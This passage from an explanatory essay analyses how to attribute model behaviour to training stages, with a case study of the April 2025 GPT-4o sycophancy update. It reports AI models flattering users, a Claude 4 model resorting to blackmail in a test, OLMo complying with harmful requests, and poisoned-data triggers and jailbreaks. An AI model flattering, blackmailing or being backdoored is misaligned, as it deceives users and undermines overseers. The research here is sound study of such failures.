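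The last stage also needs no estimate, because skipping it means going back to the checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from before it began. When there are only a few stages, retraining may even be quicker than estimating. With three equal stages, skipping the first means rerunning two and skipping the second means rerunning one, which together take as long as one ordinary training run. Training an image network called ResNet-18 on 8,000 faces took 824 seconds. Training it while recording what the estimator needs took 2,903 seconds, and the attribution took another 820.

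The estimator is most useful when training is divided into dozens or hundreds of short stages. With 100 equal stages, skipping each in turn would take about as much computation as 50 full runs. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided training on the faces into ten stages and looked for those that had taught the hair-color model to recognize gender. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and skipping the lowest-scoring one raised it by 0.086. This is better evidence for the method than the correlations, because it shows that the scores can be used to find a stage worth removing.

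The method also works less well when the cause is spread out. Zhang and colleagues tested it with poisoned images, which teach a network to give a chosen label whenever it sees a hidden trigger. The scores clearly identified the bad batches when each batch was entirely clean or entirely poisoned, but no longer separated good batches from bad when every batch contained some of both. An attacker who could scatter documents through a pretraining set would create the second situation, for which Zhang and colleagues recommend methods that work on single examples. Their method has not yet been shown to work on the largest models, and they describe this as an open question.

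### What takes the place of a skipped stage

"The stage had not occurred" can mean several things, and the choice of meaning can change whether a stage raised or lowered the result. Suppose the learning rate in the one-parameter example falls from ½ at step 1 to ¼ at step 2, so that the parameter goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.875. If we skip step 1 and step 2 keeps its rate of ¼, the parameter moves a quarter of the way from 0 to 2 and ends at 0.5, so the effect of step 1 is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375. But if the schedule starts with the first step actually taken, step 2 gets the rate ½ and the parameter ends at 1, so the effect of step 1 is 0.875 − 1 = −0.125.

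Zhang and colleagues use both readings. When they skip a few bad batches, they continue the learning-rate schedule as if the steps had taken place, but when they skip a whole stage, they start the next one from the earlier checkpoint and reset the momentum and schedule. Both choices are sensible, since a developer who dropped a stage would probably run the next one as a fresh job. But they mean that batch scores and stage scores measure slightly different things.

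In real training too, whether late data helps can depend on the learning-rate schedule. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which developers raised the share of carefully chosen data in the last 10% of a run. This gave the best benchmark score when the learning rate stayed constant and then dropped at the end, but slightly lowered the score when the rate declined smoothly throughout.

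Skipping a stage can also change the later training data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. A model that had skipped an earlier stage would produce different answers and so learn from different data, whereas the estimator assumes that both runs use the same batches. Developers might also respond to a poor result on a safety test by adding more fine-tuning until the model passed, much as the assassin with two chances poisons the water later if he has not done so already.

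Skipping pretraining is rarely informative. Fine-tuning a network with random parameters on a small set of conversations would not produce a usable chatbot, so almost everything a chatbot does, good or bad, has pretraining as a but-for cause. Swapping one version of a stage for another is usually more useful. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three seeds per combination. It then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question.

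Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Pretraining therefore mattered more, although neither grouping fit closely. The two pretrained models differ in size and design, so swapping them changed more than the pretraining data. The pattern held for Llama 2 and Mistral models of the same size that other people had fine-tuned, which makes size a less likely explanation.

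*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning. It reports that pretrained models almost never follow misleading cues, such as an answer suggested in the prompt, and that fine-tuning for helpful behavior makes the internal signal for these biases three to five times as strong. Both this finding and the earlier one could be true. The two studies look at different biases, and even for a single bias, fine-tuning could be necessary for it to appear at all, while pretraining determines which form it takes.

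### Comparing trained texts with untrained ones

Researchers can estimate some effects without rerunning training if the developers held back part of the data. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorization as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. It estimates this effect using difference-in-differences, a method from economics. Suppose the average log-likelihood of a group of texts rises by 10 between the checkpoint just before the model trains on them and some later checkpoint. If the average for held-out texts rises by 7 over the same period, the first group's average would probably have risen by 7 without training on those texts, so the estimated memorization is 3.

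The main assumption is that both groups would have improved equally without the training. This is reasonable when the developers shuffled the data at random, as they did for the Pythia models that Lesci and colleagues studied. Pythia's developers released a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, so the estimates treat each block of 1,000 batches as a unit, in effect a short training stage.

Larger models memorized more and for longer. Memorization was strongest right after training on a text, especially when the learning rate was high, and leveled off about 25,000 steps later. By the end of the first pass through the data, many blocks of text were no longer detectably memorized, and the most recent blocks were memorized most. Lesci and colleagues suggest that late updates are too small to overwrite what came just before. A developer who had to include sensitive texts could therefore put them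 early in training.

The method measures only what a block taught the model about the block's own texts, not, for example, whether the block made the model ruder. Repeated texts are also a problem. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found that near-duplicates sharply reduce the measured effect of including a text, even when the model can almost reproduce that text.

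Developers could make such comparisons possible for other decisions by planning them before training. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses a random split of Wikipedia documents to estimate how giving documents extra weight in training affects memorization, and recommends that developers keep such splits for later reporting. This precaution seems to take little effort, and developers cannot randomize the data after the run is over.

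### Who draws the boundaries

Zhang and colleagues say that choosing the stages sets how detailed the question is and adds no separate modeling assumption. That holds for their estimates, which are sums and so give the same total however one divides the run, but not for the true effects. In the opening example, the training has an effect of 1.25 when treated as one stage, but when it is split into two, the stages' effects add up to 1.

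Other measures do add up, but they answer different questions:

| Measure | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Change while the step ran | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.25 |

The second row compares the model before and after each step. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses this approach to study why models write summaries that misrepresent their sources. It scores a fixed set of the final model's summaries with the checkpoint from each stage, which shows when the preference for unfaithful summaries arose. The comparison is quick and needs no imagined run, but it assigns the full 0.5 to step 1, even though half of that was gone by the end.

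Step 1 adds 0.5 on its own and 0.25 if step 2 is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. For three stages, calculating the value requires results for all eight combinations, including some that no developer would run, such as reinforcement learning without pretraining.

*TuCo* (2025) measures what percentage of a single model response comes from fine-tuning, by isolating the effect of fine-tuning on the network's internal computation. It finds that this percentage falls when the prompt contains a jailbreak, a trick for getting around the model's safety training. The measure is useful for understanding jailbreaks, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without fine-tuning.

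The stages in a developer's plan may not match the stages in which a network learns. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) shows that one example's influence on another can peak or change sign when a network passes from one phase of learning to the next. A long planned stage that spans such a change could contain large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel out.

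The boundaries between stages matter most when they separate organizations. If one company pretrains a model and another fine-tunes it, each stage's score looks like a score for the company that ran it. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating these scores as proof of fault, because a stage also reflects earlier choices about collecting and labeling data. They add that a developer could publish only the results that suit it.

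### Stages that need or replace each other

Some abilities depend on two stages of training together. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems set in different kinds of story. One kind was rare in pretraining and appeared there only in its simplest form. When it made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve harder problems of that kind. At 1%, reinforcement learning worked even on problems with 20 operations, and success rates rose by up to 60 percentage points.

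That gain disappears if we remove either the 1% or the reinforcement learning, so each is a but-for cause of all 60 points, and their effects add up to 120. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore suggests choosing the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, for what it lets later training achieve and not only for how well the model scores when the stage ends. Comparing scores before and after mid-training would miss this kind of contribution.

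A later stage of training can also cancel most of an earlier stage's effect on what a model chooses. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes models mid-trained on a "Charter" meant to give them a particular motivation. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the Charter made models 34% more likely than a control to act on that motivation, but after one form of reinforcement learning the difference was only 8%. Some models that reasoned in writing still quoted the Charter word for word before choosing against it. The models had still learned a lot from mid-training, even though skipping it would hardly have changed what they chose.

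The result can depend on how the models are tested. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares two pretraining mixtures followed by the same kind of fine-tuning. Both models almost never misbehaved in freely generated text, but prompts designed to bring out misbehavior showed that one was still more prone to it.

Redundant stages are the hardest case for a but-for test, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that they may be common. A model given text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining was misaligned in 13.2% of tests after all later training, compared with 15.2% for a model given such text only in the last 1% of pretraining. A developer who did both might find that skipping either one made little difference.

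The one-parameter model shows what goes wrong. Let the target be 1 at both steps, and let each step move the parameter all the way to it:

| | As it happened | Step 1 skipped | Step 2 skipped | Step 1 skipped, step 2's update held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Skipping either step alone changes nothing, but skipping both would leave the parameter at 0. Zhang and colleagues' estimator gives 0 for each step and therefore 0 for the two together, although their true combined effect is 1. So it can miss the effect of a lesson repeated many times within a stage, even when it is used to estimate the effect of the whole stage. A company could also divide its training into two stages and correctly say that neither made a difference.

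The HP definition can distinguish the two steps if the causal model has a variable for each step's update. Step 1 moved the parameter by 1, after which no further change was needed, so step 2's actual update was 0. If we hold that update at 0 and skip step 1, the parameter stays at 0. Step 1 is therefore a cause of the final value and step 2 is not, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Without the update variables, the cause is both steps together, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

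Running this test on a real network would mean skipping a stage and then adding the recorded updates from later stages, even though those updates were computed for a different model. That could work for a short stage but would make no sense for pretraining, because fine-tuning's updates adjust a network that has already learned a language. The researchers who tested the Charter did something similar in reverse. For their reinforcement-learning experiments, they trained the base model on the Charter, recorded the change in its parameters, and added that change to a public version of the model that had already been fine-tuned without the Charter.

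## A chatbot turns sycophantic after an update: the definitions applied to a real training failure

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed too readily. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the version from late March.

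In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called this explanation "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer one that followed three days later, which he compared to a good report on a system outage.

In that second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it updates ChatGPT by fine-tuning a pretrained model on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

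OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who worked with their newspaper to interview more than 40 current and former employees, explain it more simply. They report that OpenAI's teams found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

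### All three changes, or only the new reward

These accounts leave room for at least two causal models. Both can use the same five yes-or-no variables:

- F: training includes the new reward from user ratings.
- M: the update includes the memory change.
- D: the update includes the fresher data.
- W: the main reward signal is too weak to prevent sycophancy.
- S: the new version is markedly more sycophantic than the March one.

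In both models, S = W and the context sets F, M and D to 1. In the joint model, the main signal becomes too weak only if OpenAI makes all three changes, so W = min(F, M, D). In the reward model, the new reward is enough and the other changes make no difference, so W = F.

In the joint model, setting any one of the three changes to 0 makes W and S equal to 0, so each change is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. In the reward model, the new reward is a but-for cause with responsibility 1, while the memory change and the fresher data have responsibility 0. The responsibility of an engineer who worked on memory would therefore depend on which model is used, even though the facts of the incident are the same.

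The weakened main signal is a but-for cause in both models. OpenAI could therefore have fixed the problem by strengthening that signal, without finding out which model was right. This assumes that the changes caused sycophancy only by weakening the signal. That is uncertain, because user ratings may also have rewarded flattery directly.

OpenAI's account of changes that "may have played a part" fits the joint model better, but its lack of evidence about memory fits the reward model better. The newspaper's account seems to favor the reward model but doesn't rule out the joint one. In both models, sycophancy would not have appeared without the new reward, so confirming this would not distinguish between them.

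To tell the causal models apart, OpenAI would have to retrain with some of the changes left out and measure how sycophantic the resulting chatbot is. The table includes a third causal model, in which the new reward alone is enough and so are the other two changes together, so W = max(F, min(M, D)).

| | Joint | Reward | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the retrained model sycophantic?** | | | |
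| All three changes | yes | yes | yes |
| Memory and data, no new reward | no | no | yes |
| New reward only | no | yes | yes |
| **Degree of responsibility** | | | |
| New reward | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Memory change | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fresher data | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Adding only the suspected new reward to the March recipe is a more useful experiment than leaving that reward out of the update, which gives the same result in the joint and reward models. If adding it produces a sycophantic chatbot, the joint model is wrong. A developer who ran both experiments, ideally with several seeds each, could distinguish all three models.

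OpenAI's two posts report no such experiment, and the company does not appear to have published one since. It may not have needed to retrain the model to run one. OpenAI says it tests many adjustments independently before combining them, so it may have kept versions with only one change. Those tests could not settle the matter at the time, because OpenAI's release process did not include a sycophancy test, but once it had such a test, it could have run it on any versions it had kept.

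Any such experiment also needs a measure of sycophancy, and the choice of measure could affect the result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. A measure based on this definition would miss much of what OpenAI observed, such as fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, give evidence that two kinds of sycophancy can come from different stages of training. They tested 13 open models, from pretrained versions to finished ones, on multiple-choice questions. Adding a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" to the prompt shifted the answer probabilities in every pretrained model, and a suggestion from a professor shifted them more than one from an unreliable source. When the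 user instead objected after the model had answered, pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every model with further training gave in more often.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* had reported that pretrained models almost never follow misleading cues. Yao and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on both the model's initial confidence in it and the strength of the suggestion's influence, so they measured the two separately. They did not test GPT-4o, but OpenAI's changes could still have been jointly necessary for one kind of sycophancy while the new reward was enough for another. A single variable S would not distinguish the two kinds.

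### The decision to release

In every version of the training model, the decision to release the update was a but-for cause of users receiving it. How blameworthy the decision was depends on what the people who made it knew.

OpenAI says its offline tests before the launch generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, those users were also more likely to come back every day. But some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of this but decided to launch it, which it later called "the wrong call".

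Accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI acknowledges having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but says nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never reported it as sycophancy.

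Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends on how much the release raised the chance of the outcome compared with an alternative, and falls if the alternative was more burdensome. Here the outcome is S, a version markedly more sycophantic than March's. Nobody has published the decision-makers' probabilities, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose they started with a 0.2 chance that the update was sycophantic in this sense. A successful user trial sounds reassuring, but people may like a version because it is better or because it flatters them. If users would prefer the new version with probability 0.9 if it is sycophantic and 0.6 if it isn't, their preference raises the chance of sycophancy from 0.2 to 0.27:

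0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

Suppose that testers would find the model slightly off with probability 0.7 if it is sycophantic and 0.2 if it isn't. If their impressions are otherwise independent of the trial, they raise the chance of sycophancy to 0.57. Decision-makers who took the trial as a sign that all was well might have put that chance at 0.1. The direction of the first step matters more than the exact figures. As long as flattery makes users more likely to prefer a version, a good result in a user trial should make a developer slightly more worried about flattery.

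OpenAI had at least two alternatives. It could have kept the March version, which brings the chance of S to 0 but gives up the update's improvements. Or it could have delayed the update to test for sycophancy. Suppose the test would have caught the problem three times out of four, that keeping the March version costs 6 units more than releasing, that delaying costs 2 more, and that N is 10:

| Chance that the update is sycophantic | Compared with keeping the March version | Compared with delaying for a test | Degree of blameworthiness |
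|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For example, if the chance is 0.57, delaying lowers the probability of the outcome by three quarters of that, or 0.43, and 0.43 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.34. The degree is the larger of the two results in each row. So arguing that the whole update was too valuable to abandon doesn't help OpenAI much if a short delay would have sacrificed little.

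Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was under way but unfinished, so the cost of testing might not have been low. If finishing a test would have cost 8 units, the comparison with delaying gives only 0.09, and the degree in the second row falls to 0.23. But they also note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI didn't have one by 2025.

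OpenAI's case is that it relied on its usual evidence, that this evidence was good, and that the contrary evidence was subjective. It also reversed the update within days. But the formula ignores what happened after the release, so neither the reversal nor the backlash changes the degree of blameworthiness for it.

The critics' case is mainly about what OpenAI should have believed. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's own published guidance for its models discouraged sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". These points make it hard to defend a probability near 0, but they don't show that OpenAI's probability should have been as high as 0.57, because a company can know that a kind of failure exists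 without expecting it in a particular update.

If the testers strongly suspected sycophancy and the executives did not, OpenAI's degree also depends on which group's probabilities represent the company's. The same problem arose with the committee that failed to pass its bill. Using the testers' probabilities seems fairer here, because OpenAI had asked for their judgment and could easily have asked what they meant by "off".

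The cost of withholding the update is harder to determine. OpenAI would have given up some of the increase in daily use, which counts as a cost if any commercial loss does. But if people came back more often partly because the model flattered them, the company would be counting the harm itself as a reason to take the risk. A critic could reasonably subtract the increase that flattery caused, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how large it was.

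### Restoring the March version

The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the April release that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and these included the March update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

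Whether the April changes were causes depends on the outcome chosen. They can be causes of ChatGPT becoming *more* sycophantic than it was in March. But if the outcome is that ChatGPT was too sycophantic, leaving out all three changes would not have prevented it, and none of them is a cause in any of the three models.

This matters for the most serious harms. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases should not all be attributed to the withdrawn April update, because it was in general use for only a few days and the newspaper describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer. For harms after April, the decision to restore the March version is often more relevant. By then ignorance was a much weaker defense, because Altman had publicly acknowledged the problem. The argument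 would mostly be about whether better math and coding justified leaving hundreds of millions of people with a model that the company knew was too agreeable.

### Goblins, harmful requests and blackmail

A year later, OpenAI published a more detailed investigation of a much less serious problem. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model launched in November 2025. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select.

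The investigators first found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. They then compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. Finally, they tracked the model through training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, which suggested that the behavior had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

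This is much better evidence than OpenAI published about sycophancy, because comparing answers to the same task shows what the reward favored. But it is not a but-for test, since OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward. Another change could therefore have contributed to the increase.

Removing a reward might come too late to stop the habit it caused, as GPT-5.5 shows. OpenAI never launched that model with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures even more often than its predecessor. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with creature words. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing one model's answers to train later ones, which can keep a habit in the data after its original reward is gone. If so, leaving out the reward only when training the later model would change little, even though the reward originally caused the habit.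 OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered the data.

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, ran a kind of retraining experiment that neither OpenAI investigation included. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the nonprofit Ai2, had learned to comply with certain harmful requests it used to refuse during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to find the training examples responsible. It then removed those examples and retrained the model. The harmful behavior fell by 63% without a loss in general performance.

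The removed examples, as a group, pass the but-for test for the behavior that disappeared. The remaining 37% may have come from examples that the probe missed, or from the rest of the training. Goodfire did not develop OLMo, but it could repeat the post-training with some of the data removed because Ai2 had made the whole process public. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-4o.

A missing part of training can also be to blame. When Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, it considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or whether the behavior had spread from some unrelated part of training. It concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible, because they left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. But any training run leaves out countless examples that might have prevented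 a failure. As with the 100 doctors who did not treat Billy, the equations alone don't determine which omissions matter, so the explanation also depends on a view of what safety training should have covered.

### When a court may presume the cause

Someone harmed by a chatbot may not need to identify the change in training that was responsible. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and counts medically recognized harm to psychological health as damage. Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely and, despite the disclosure of evidence, faces excessive difficulties in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The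 defendant may rebut the presumption. The directive's introduction gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that they face excessive difficulties. The directive, as corrected in May 2026, applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It therefore comes too late for the April 2025 update, although a substantial software update after the start date can count as a new product. Because the presumed causal link runs from the defect to the damage, a claimant who could show that excessive sycophancy was a defect and had probably harmed them would not need the court to decide whether the new reward had caused the sycophancy alone or only in combination with the other changes.
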